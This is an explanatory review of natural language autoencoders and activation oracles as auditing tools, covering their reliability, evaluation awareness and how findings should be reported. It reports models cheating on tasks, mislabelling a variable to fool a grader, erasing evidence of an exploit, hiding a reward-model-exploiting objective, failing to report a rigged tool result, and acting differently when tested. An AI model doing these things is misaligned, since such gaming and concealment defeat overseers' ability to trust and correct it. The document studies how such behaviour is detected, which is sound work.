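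In the Russian conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt reached the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected a fault in the training data and later found examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with an answer in the original language. This is one of the best cases for NLAs, because the descriptions led the researchers to a cause they could confirm without the NLA.

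The LessWrong post *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* describes a test on artificial vectors, each combining the J-space part of one concept with the remainder of another, such as loneliness and justice. The target model named only the concept in the J-space part, but the NLA named both, and none of the controls produced a false positive. The author built the vectors directly, so the NLA can't have got this result by summarizing an input text.

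A vector made from two clear concepts is probably much easier to describe than an ordinary activation. When the same author tried the NLA on counting the characters in a line, it produced only vague confabulations about the situation and omitted the count, which the Jacobian lens did show.

A detail in a description that wasn't in the prompt can still come from the verbalizer's weights rather than the activations. In Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden objective, some descriptions named the invented Oxford study, but the verbalizer had started as a copy of a model trained on documents about that study. The name was a useful lead for an auditor whichever model it came from, because both models had learned it from the same documents.

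### Questions that suggest their own answers

Activation oracles have an additional source of error, because the question can suggest an answer. If an auditor asks whether the model believes the user is Russian, an oracle can answer yes only because the question makes that answer plausible. The NLA's references to Russian are better evidence, since its fixed prompt doesn't mention any language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Opus 4.6 as oracles and found that simply rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. In a test of whether the model had deliberately given a poor answer for safety reasons, one wording asked why the assistant had answered as it did, while another asked whether it had acted out of ethical concern, which gives away the likely explanation.

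The oracles were also confident when they were wrong. In one case, the request was about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle explained the model's answer with an invented story about users choosing a memorable brand name. That explanation is easy to reject, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found oracles' errors harder to interpret than NLAs' errors, because an oracle can build a false answer around the question.

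On one test, some oracles reproduced the tokens that came before an activation instead of answering the question. They had been trained to do this on two or three million sequences before they were trained to answer questions. Oracles with less of this earlier training were often competitive with those that started from an NLA, and they took less compute to train.

All these oracles learned to answer questions from a single, narrow dataset, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think probably made them less reliable. Better training helps, but Bauer and colleagues still found frequent hallucinations after nearly doubling their benchmark score. An auditor who uses an oracle can at least ask the same question in several ways, including one that suggests the opposite answer.

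### Attempts to reduce false claims

Changing the verbalizer's reward has had mixed results. Bazzani and Mossing's penalty for false claims mainly made descriptions vaguer, and Zhao and colleagues' preference training led to repetition and lost facts. Dingeto's reward for grounded claims didn't measurably raise the share of claims that were grounded, no matter how strict the threshold for grounding was.

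Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA is more promising, although its new reward may not be the only reason it made fewer unsupported claims. In the four-kings example, its verbalizer could be rewarded for ruling out two of the kings without having to name one.

A vague description is sometimes the most accurate one. If an activation doesn't determine which king a text is about, "a Joseon king" loses nothing that the activation held. The penalty becomes harmful when it also removes specifics that the verbalizer could have reported correctly. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare the vaguer descriptions with probes on the same activations.

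Rewarding truth is also limited because the judge can check claims only against the text. This trains the verbalizer to be accurate about things an auditor could find by reading the transcript. The main reason to read a model's activations is to find out what it suspects or intends, and training can't reward accurate claims about that without an independent way to check them.

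## Identifying an activation versus saying what is true of it

A name can reliably identify someone even if it describes them falsely. If a group of friends calls a very large man Tiny, everyone in the group knows whom the nickname refers to, but a stranger who heard it would expect a small man.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can succeed in the same way. The reconstructor is like the friends. The text scores well if the reconstructor can use it to identify the activation the verbalizer received. An auditor is more like the stranger, who takes the text as a description of what the model is doing.

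### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reconstruction score depends only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
2. To score well, a text therefore only has to identify the activation.
3. A text can identify an activation while giving a false account of what the activation does, or no account at all.
4. So a high score doesn't show that the text's account is true.

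Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with an invented description that makes two claims about an activation: that it responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and that it represents the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first claim identifies the activation, and the second explains what it does. If the reconstructor can rebuild the vector from the first claim alone, deleting the explanation won't change the score. Replacing the explanation with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, won't change the score either, unless the new words shift the rebuilt vector. Altering the activation would expose the false explanation, because the model's behaviour wouldn't change in the way that explanation predicts.

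By definition, the score compares only vectors, so a text only has to identify the activation. But an arbitrary nickname wouldn't be enough. The name Tiny worked because the friends had learned it for one man, whereas a verbalizer has to describe activations that neither it nor the reconstructor has processed before. It has to combine words that already have a settled effect on the reconstructor, such as "Korean" and "chronicle". If those words keep their ordinary meanings, a text that identifies an activation will usually get something right about the input.

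Descriptions can be far better at identifying an activation than at saying what is true of it. Denamganaï cites a result from Chalnev in which descriptions were used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But probes beat the same verbalizer's descriptions on every classification task. Chalnev interpreted the retrieval result as a sign "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

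Nobody has directly tested whether a false account of an activation's role scores as well as a true one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions, but only claims about the input text. They found that false claims related to the text mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor responds to how near the words are to the right region of activation space, and that truth helps only because true claims tend to be nearest.

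The experiment with even numbers shows, however, that words about more than the topic of the text can affect the reconstruction. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations produced a vector that changed the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but correctly point out that only the steering, not the score, tested what the state does. They add that the state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a disposition toward certain outputs, since all of these might respond to the same steering.

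They suggest making this experiment a routine check. An auditor would edit the part of a description that explains what the activation does, then rebuild the activation from both versions. If the two rebuilt vectors are nearly the same, the score gives that explanation no support. If they differ, the auditor can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

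Another option is to train on accurate accounts from the start. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to describe what their features encode, how their activations affect one another and which input tokens influence the output. The correct answers came from existing interpretability methods, so this training rewards accuracy only about things researchers can already measure.

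That limit also affects the usual advice to treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that nobody knows the true answer for strategic deception or hidden objectives in a production model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions of evaluation awareness by making test prompts more realistic and by steering the model toward and away from a direction associated with being tested. Mentions of evaluation in the descriptions generally changed as expected.

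Šekrst and Geld reply that a state encoding artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. This is plausible for the more realistic prompts but less convincing for the steering, because the researchers found the direction by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched prompt that did not.

### Chains of thought and human introspection

Šekrst and Geld see the same problem in chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Training often rewards the answer, which can be correct even if the model didn't follow the written steps. When researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, models often gave the same answer. Models also followed misleading hints in their prompts without mentioning them.

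The parallel is imperfect because a chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, so it might be part of the process it describes. An NLA description never affects what the target model does, because a separate model writes it afterwards.

People also give convincing reasons that can't be the real ones. In a 2005 experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Many participants didn't notice the swap and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. The researchers knew these explanations were wrong only because they had recorded the original choices. Auditors rarely have such a record of what a model was doing.

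But people don't make up everything they report. Šekrst and Geld cite later work in which participants' reports drew on both their own evidence and misleading feedback, and the feedback had more influence when their own evidence was weak. People are also fairly good at reporting what they were attending to, which psychologists distinguish from explaining why they made a decision. A verbalizer works so differently from a person that we can't use these findings to estimate how often its descriptions are wrong. The comparison supports only the point that a coherent explanation may be false.

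### Swapping two words

Denamganaï proved that identifying an activation is distinct from describing it. Suppose an NLA handles only two activations, one from a conversation about trademarks and one from a conversation about copyright, and describes each in one word. Now suppose the verbalizer writes "copyright" wherever it used to write "trademark", and vice versa, and the reconstructor swaps the words back before it rebuilds the activation.

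| Activation | Original description | Description after the swap | Rebuilt activation in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trademark conversation: (1, 0) | "trademark" | "copyright" | (0.96, 0.28) |
| Copyright conversation: (0.6, 0.8) | "copyright" | "trademark" | (0.8, 0.6) |

The fraction of variance explained is 0.6 both before and after the swap, but a person reading the descriptions is right both times before it and wrong both times after.

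The proof generalises this to any consistent relabelling σ of all possible texts. With V for the verbalizer, R for the reconstructor and σ⁻¹ for undoing the relabelling:

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The rebuilt activations are identical, so any score that depends only on them is identical too. But a person can use the descriptions only if the verbalizer uses words the way that person does. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore does not guarantee that a reader will learn anything true.

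The proof covers scores for descriptions that the verbalizer wrote, not tests that edit those descriptions, such as Dingeto's claim-by-claim audit. It also leaves open whether, among the NLAs people actually train, those with higher scores tend to be easier to read correctly.

### Picking the true account from a lineup

NLA training never rewards a description for ruling out a false account of the same activation. Denamganaï tested whether descriptions do so anyway, using the public NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on real chatbot conversations, 96 for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. The NLA described one activation near the end of each conversation.

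A language model given the conversation wrote a short, true account of one aspect of it, such as the topic or the user's requests. The model then wrote up to eight fluent altered versions, changing one or two claims in each. For example, one true account mentions a "reality-shifting adventure", and an altered version mentions a time-travelling one. Denamganaï kept an altered version only if its new words did not appear in the conversation and a judge model with the transcript chose the true account regardless of the order in which the two were shown.

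Another judge model then received the NLA's description and had to pick the true account. The lineup score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, so guessing gives 0.5. But the wording of a lineup can give the answer away, for instance if the edited sentences sound slightly odd. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with a description from a different conversation and used that result as a floor:

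gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With Qwen's descriptions, the judge scored 0.615, which is 12% of the way from the floor of 0.563 to a perfect score.

In an easier version, the other accounts in the lineup were true accounts of different conversations, so the judge only had to identify the right conversation. These are the gains in both versions:

| What the judge read | Identifying the conversation | Telling the true account from its rivals |
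|---|---|---|
| Transcript (Qwen's conversations) | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Qwen NLA description | 73% | 12% |
| Gemma NLA description | 77% | 26% |
| Gemma activation oracle, at the NLA's layer | 60% | 19% |
| Gemma activation oracle, at its default layer | 47% | 8% |
| Qwen logit lens | 6% | 2% (within chance) |
| Gemma logit lens | 21% | 7% |

Rewording the true account so that it no longer shared its phrasing with the rivals lowered the transcript gain to 92% and left the gains from the NLA descriptions about the same. The judge was evidently using the descriptions, since it nearly always chose correctly when Denamganaï added the same nonsense word to a description and to the true account.

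Denamganaï also tried replacing the judge with the NLA's reconstructor, which converted accounts and descriptions into vectors for comparison, and with a linear probe on the activation. With all three methods, the gains for identifying Qwen's conversations were 58% to 74%. The gains for rejecting rivals were about 18% with the reconstructor and the probe, but fell to 7% or less when the true account was in different words, which is within the range expected by chance.

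The transcript's near-perfect result is partly due to the experiment's design, because a judge with the transcript had already approved every rival. The data-processing inequality also implies that no description of the activation can do better than the transcript on facts the transcript settles, so the experiment's contribution is to measure the size of the gap.

Much of that gap may come from the activation rather than the verbalizer, since the probe did poorly too. This fits Dingeto's finding that a single activation holds the gist of a text but few of its details. Oracles can probably do better than the oracle's figures here, because Denamganaï gave it only the prompt "Describe this text." and never asked it about the accounts.

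### Did the hint cause the answer?

The transcript shows an auditor what a user asked for, but it may not show why the model answered as it did. An NLA would be more useful if it could reveal that. To test whether it can, Denamganaï gave Qwen multiple-choice questions to answer with a single letter. The model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of four hints, which included a professor's opinion and grading code that revealed an answer.

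On one question, the model chose B without a hint. It switched to D when told that the professor favoured D, and still chose B when told that the professor favoured B. The hint changed the answer only in the first case, but in both transcripts the model chooses the letter named in the hint. The judge needed the run without a hint to distinguish the two cases, and was not given it.

At the token just before the answer, a linear probe could distinguish the two cases. On two sets of questions, it scored 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma (chance is 0.5). None of the 465 Qwen descriptions or 630 Gemma descriptions at that token mentioned a hint. The Qwen descriptions were about the question, its topic and the moment of answering.

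No way of reading the descriptions gave a gain of more than about 8%, and text from the oracle or the logit lens gave no more than 5%. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, so a judge who knew the correct answers could often guess that the hint was responsible. To control for this shortcut, Denamganaï also scored only the cases in which every hint was wrong, and the figures above include those scores.

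The descriptions at the hint's last token did mention the hint, whether or not it later changed the answer. The hint came before the question, so the model had not yet read the question at that point. An auditor who checked that token could learn that the hint was there, but not whether it would affect the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood reports a similar pattern from an audit of two NLAs, where descriptions can mention an influence on the model but don't report whether it changed the outcome.

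As in Chalnev's tests, the comparison favours the probe because it was trained on exactly this question. Denamganaï also chose the one token position out of nine where the probe did best. Still, the activation held some information about why the model gave its answer, and the descriptions conveyed almost none of it.

Anthropic's CHIVE is a broader test of this kind. It finds unexpected behaviour in transcripts, edits the prompts and measures whether the behaviour changes. An agent with an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder then judges whether an edit had the claimed effect. The correct answers come from the measurements rather than from anyone's explanation, which is the independence Šekrst and Geld ask for.

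### Why real NLAs may do better

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an NLA that swaps "trademark" and "copyright", because the warm start on plain English summaries and the penalty for drifting from it tie the verbalizer's words to their ordinary meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved, so the two can improve together, although the proof shows that they don't have to.

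This protection depends on the quality of the warm start. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the NLA given a warm start on false statements scored nearly as well as the normal one, even though almost all its claims were implausible. Even a normal warm start gives little protection for claims about the model's processing, because it trains the verbalizer to imitate Claude's guesses about that processing.

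Paraphrase tests give further evidence that the words keep their ordinary meanings. Denamganaï had another model rewrite descriptions of 60 Qwen activations. The median rewrite rotated the rebuilt activation only 2% as far as substituting an unrelated description did. But 5% of the rewrites rotated it more than 25% as far, and a reader couldn't have told from the text which ones. The small median is good evidence against a wholesale change in what the words mean. It is much weaker evidence that the descriptions are accurate, because a false sentence also keeps its meaning when paraphrased.

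The lineup and hint experiments also covered only two models with at most 12 billion parameters, one public NLA for each, and one description per activation. Gemma's descriptions helped the judge about twice as much as Qwen's. NLAs for larger models may help more, though two separately trained NLAs can't establish a trend.

Some descriptions help to choose between specific alternatives. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen3-8B had to identify which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay spoke. It generally did this better from descriptions of its activations than from the essays themselves. A native language probably affects word choice throughout an essay, whereas the difference between a reality-shifting and a time-travelling adventure may affect only a few words. Descriptions may therefore distinguish alternatives better when the difference between them has a large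 effect on the activation.

For some audits, identifying the right concept is enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that secretly exploited the biases of reward models. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, something the researchers had not reliably observed with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that linked this to known reward-model biases. The NLA helped agents connect odd behaviours to a common cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found.

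## What an interpretability summary can claim

During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, testers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the tool's result, although it had instructions to report results accurately. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their natural language autoencoder (NLA) on the transcript, some of the descriptions referred to deception and to something being incorrect.

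An auditor could draw several conclusions from those descriptions, each requiring different evidence. No published standard defines which evidence is enough, so the table below synthesizes what the experiments so far support.

| Kind of claim | Example from the arithmetic case | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A theme is present | The activations encode that something is incorrect | Similar descriptions at several tokens, but not on unrelated texts |
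| A detail is present | The activations encode the number 491 | A probe that can tell 491 from similar numbers on matched prompts |
| The model believes or intends something | The model meant to deceive the user | Experiments that should strengthen or weaken the belief, after which descriptions and behaviour change as predicted |
| Something caused the behaviour | The model ignored the tool because it had already worked out the answer | A change to the prompt or the activations that changes the behaviour |
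| Something is absent | The model had no plan to deceive before it answered | A method that usually finds such plans when they exist |

Claims about themes need the least support because the Opus 4.6 NLA gets them right most often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions mainly for their themes.

In the arithmetic case, the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later retrieved that answer instead of the tool's. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both this early result and the tool's output, but more strongly to the early result. This evidence from a different method is good support for the causal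 claim.

The evidence about intent is weaker. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. They are probably right, but their conclusion depends on the absence of earlier references, and the attribution graphs didn't test it.

Descriptions alone are especially poor evidence for causes. They can suggest a plausible cause, but testing it requires an experiment. In the experiment with hints, descriptions at the token before the answer gave almost no information about whether a hint had changed the answer. Bazzani and Mossing cite a similar result from CHIVE, Anthropic's test of explanations against measured behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit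 to the prompt would change what the model did.

### Why a missing mention is weak evidence

Suppose we want to know whether a model has made up a record, and we think the chance is 50%. Let d be the detection rate, which is how often a description mentions the fabrication when there is one. Let f be the false-alarm rate, which is how often a description mentions one when there isn't. By Bayes' rule, a description changes the odds of a fabrication as follows:

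new odds after a mention = old odds × d / f

new odds after no mention = old odds × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, this gives:

| Detection rate | Chance of a fabrication after a mention | Chance after no mention |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 49% |
| 30% | 97% | 41% |
| 95% | 99% | 5% |

Even a verbalizer that misses 95% of fabrications provides strong evidence when it mentions one, as long as false alarms are rare. But when it doesn't mention one, we learn almost nothing. To conclude that something is absent, we need a high detection rate, and auditors seldom know theirs.

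Bazzani and Mossing show how to estimate both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. They built 62 clerical tasks, such as looking up a citation, that Qwen3-8B couldn't complete because the information it needed was missing. They kept the cases in which the model reliably invented an answer without admitting it. A judge model looked for signs of fabrication, such as the phrase "mock license records", in descriptions of the invented passage. On transcripts without a fabrication, the false-alarm rate was about 1%. The detection rate varied so much between training runs that they didn't use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

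Anthropic also reports a detection rate for whole audits. Auditing agents with an NLA found the hidden objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku 12% to 15% of the time. If such an agent investigated a new model and found nothing, a 50% suspicion that the model had a hidden objective should drop only to about 46%, even if the agent never raised false alarms. Ten independent audits with a 15% success rate would find the objective 80% of the time, but real audits with the same tools would tend to fail for the same reasons, so ten of them would find it less often.

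For the same reason, sampling more descriptions of one activation helps less than describing activations from other tokens and layers. For example, a hundred descriptions of an activation from the wrong token or layer could all miss a Taboo model's secret word.

Compute limits how much of a transcript the descriptions can cover. The Claude NLAs write about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and those from production audits are often longer. An auditor who wants to rule something out could train a probe for it, which takes little enough compute to run on every token. The probe also needs a known detection rate, and it can only rule out what its training examples represent.

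### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

A model might behave better when it recognises a safety test, so auditors want to know when it recognises one. The model's output sometimes mentions this suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA to look for suspicions that didn't appear in Opus 4.6's output.

They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls. A grading model then decided whether each description showed awareness of an evaluation. If any of the 50 did, they counted the transcript as aware.

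The grader had to separate descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe the format of a task. "This is a safety evaluation context" counted as showing awareness of a test, and "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. Their agreement shows that the grader applied the researchers' criteria well, but not that the descriptions were accurate.

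The criteria are debatable. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as aware because it mentions GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. But a model might recognise the style of a benchmark without concluding that anyone is testing it.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed things that should affect the belief and checked whether their measure changed too.

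The measure was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. In real use, it flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, a coding tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions had the theme right, but the model was not being evaluated.

The researchers then steered the model along a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, steering toward awareness of being tested raised the measure and steering away lowered it, even on two question-answering benchmarks where the model never mentioned a test.

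Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. A GPQA question about identifying a compound, for example, became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

Together, these results are good evidence that the measure rises and falls with something closely related to awareness of a test. They show that the NLA does not mention evaluations at random. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the activations encode that a prompt looks artificial, rather than a belief. That remains a plausible explanation for all the results except the steering.

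In the blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. Surprisingly, Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion of a test more often than the NLA measure detected awareness of one.

Sampling explains part of this. If the model states its suspicion in a 50-token passage of a 5,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one from that passage only about 40% of the time. But the researchers found that even descriptions of tokens immediately before or after the statement didn't mention a test. Either the activations at those tokens didn't clearly encode the suspicion or the verbalizer left it out. The NLA can presumably also miss suspicions that the model never states.

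### Why the measure is relative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise against reading the measure as a probability. A result of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and they call the rule that any one of 50 descriptions is enough "arbitrary". A simple calculation shows how much the rule matters. If each description mentions an evaluation with probability q, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one mention among n descriptions is:

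1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

On SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, the measure was 26%. With 50 descriptions per transcript, this would follow from a q of only 0.6%. For real conversations on Claude.ai, it was below 1%, which corresponds to a q of at most about 0.02%. With other sample sizes, the same two values of q would give very different headlines:

| Descriptions per transcript | Coding benchmark (q = 0.6%) | Real conversations (q = 0.02%) |
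|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 26% | 1% |
| 200 | 70% | 4% |

Mentions within a transcript are unlikely to be independent, so the real numbers would differ. But the benchmark stays well above real conversations in every row, so the 26% is informative only as part of that comparison. The rule also magnifies false alarms. If one description in a thousand mentioned an evaluation by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware.

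Auditors could instead ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the model might combine clues it hadn't combined while responding, and that it might not answer honestly. They speculate that a verbalizer has fewer chances to draw new conclusions because it receives only one activation, though they acknowledge that it could still infer things the activation doesn't encode.

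### Two findings with independent confirmation

The best argument for using descriptions is that they have led auditors to facts that other evidence then confirmed. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian and other languages. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained half-translated examples, which they later found.

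The search was a strong check because it could easily have failed. It was also independent of the NLA, since anyone can read the training examples. The problem would have been hard to find with an activation oracle, because an auditor would first have had to think to ask about the user's native language.

The training data indicates where the behaviour probably came from, but it doesn't confirm every phrase in the descriptions. The faulty examples could have taught the model that certain cues in English text precede a Russian answer. A description might express this link as a belief about the user, even if the model had no such belief. To show that the examples caused the behaviour, someone would have to retrain the model without them.

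The other example is the audit of a Claude 3.5 Haiku model that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective, so they knew the correct answer. Listing odd behaviours was not enough for an auditing agent to succeed; it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known biases of reward models. Without an NLA or access to the training data, agents succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

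The NLA agents' success rate of 12% to 15% is still low, but in a real audit one success may be all that's needed, provided that someone can then confirm it. Several features of the setup probably helped the NLA, however:

- The researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.
- The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned about the biases too.
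- The model that graded the agents' reports had instructions to accept evidence from the target model's internals. The researchers added this rule because an earlier grader gave such reports too little credit. It is a reasonable rule, but it means that a report could succeed by quoting descriptions.

The NLA also gave agents no further advantage when an easier method was available. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often typed in "reward model" and found the incriminating documents almost immediately.

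### How developers and commentators word these findings

Anthropic uses verbs of very different strengths in its announcement of NLAs. It writes that NLAs "suggested" that Claude believed it was being tested, that descriptions "show signs of" awareness, and that NLAs "revealed" that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection after it cheated on a task.

The research paper describes what is probably the same case. Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a variable named "No_macro_used", which it set to true. The descriptions suggest that the model was reasoning about a grader and meant the variable to mislead it. Anyone can confirm from the script that it uses a macro and that the variable is therefore wrong. The grader appears only in the descriptions, so "suggest" is a better verb than "revealed" for the model's reasoning about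 it. Bazzani and Mossing are similarly careful about another version of Mythos Preview, which removed evidence of an exploit it had written. They write that the descriptions "characterized the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection".

People often describe a result less carefully as it spreads. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an article about the announcement, states the coding result as a fact about Claude's thoughts. It also warns that descriptions can be false and depend on the layer, and that auditors should validate repeated themes before treating them as findings. Readers who remember the coding result may not remember these warnings.

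| Wording of the same result | What it leads a reader to believe |
|---|---|
| "Claude is thinking it is being tested" (*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*) | The model has this thought, and researchers have observed it |
| NLAs "indicate that Claude is aware" of the evaluation on 26% of problems (Anthropic) | A tool gives evidence of a belief, which the model holds 26% of the time |
| On 26% of problems, at least one of 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation | Mentions occur at a rate that depends on the number of descriptions |

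The last version is the least exciting, but only it would still be true if the model turned out to be recognising the benchmark's style.

System cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's capabilities and risks, now regularly include interpretability results. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". Anthropic claims only that the activations contain this information, not that the model believes it is being tested or acts on the information. The card discusses behaviour separately and reports only modest effects so far.

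*Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary, reports that Anthropic found Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. *41 days*, a newsletter article, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed unspoken reasoning about a grader in about 5% of training episodes. The lower figure doesn't show that awareness fell, because the two figures count different things, one in behavioural tests and the other in training.

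The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a more ambitious measure. An investigator model with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the internal evidence connects the model's awareness to "a concrete choice or action". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) points out that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

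The model may have recognised a test in more than 43% of transcripts, because those in which it recognised one and did nothing about it would score 5 or lower and so not be counted. A reader could easily miss this, and the post criticises the card for such unclear wording and for giving almost no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour or in which direction.

The definition also includes the causal claim that awareness shaped a choice. A judge makes this claim by reading evidence from inside the model, but the results from CHIVE are a reason to doubt that this is enough.

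A direct test changes what the model knows and measures its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such a test on Claude Fable 5.2, the companion model to Mythos 5.2, in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Telling the model in one added line of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

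This result is tentative and comes from one artificial environment. It shows that telling Fable 5.2 about a test can change its behaviour, but not how often a suspicion the model formed on its own does so, which is what the 43% is supposed to measure.

Claims of absence need equally careful wording. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring "did not find any instances" of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or long-term strategic deception. This wording describes the outcome of a search, which is better than stating that the model doesn't do these things. The detection rate determines how reassuring that outcome is. The same summary describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and describes this as "weak evidence" that it may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's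 *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### What a report should state

No developer or research group has set a standard for reporting what descriptions show. The following proposal is a synthesis of the problems that researchers have found so far. A report that relies on descriptions should give:

- **Layer:** which layer the activations came from, and whether the auditors tried others.
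- **Tokens:** how many tokens they sampled, how they chose them and how many mentions counted as a positive result.
- **Reconstruction score:** the fraction of variance explained (FVE), measured on the same kind of text as the audit. A low score is a warning, but a high one doesn't show that the claims are true.
- **False claims:** how often the text contradicts or fails to support the NLA's claims, with separate figures for themes and details, and how often the finding appears in transcripts where it shouldn't.
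- **Detection rate:** how often the method finds the content in cases where it is known to be present. Any claim of absence needs this.
- **Corroboration:** which independent check the auditors ran, which claim it tested, and how well someone could have done with the transcript alone.
- **Training:** whether the descriptions played any part in training the target model. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding models for benign-looking descriptions would teach them to satisfy whoever reads the descriptions.

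For the coding benchmark result, a report might state: "We used an NLA on a layer about two thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.6 (FVE 0.61) to describe 50 random response tokens per transcript. At least one description mentioned an evaluation on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. On ordinary text, about 64% of this NLA's claims about themes are supported. In several other evaluations, mentions generally changed as expected when we steered the model or made prompts more realistic. We don't know the detection rate."

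That last sentence will be hard to improve on, because measuring the rate requires transcripts where the model is known to have recognised a test without saying so.
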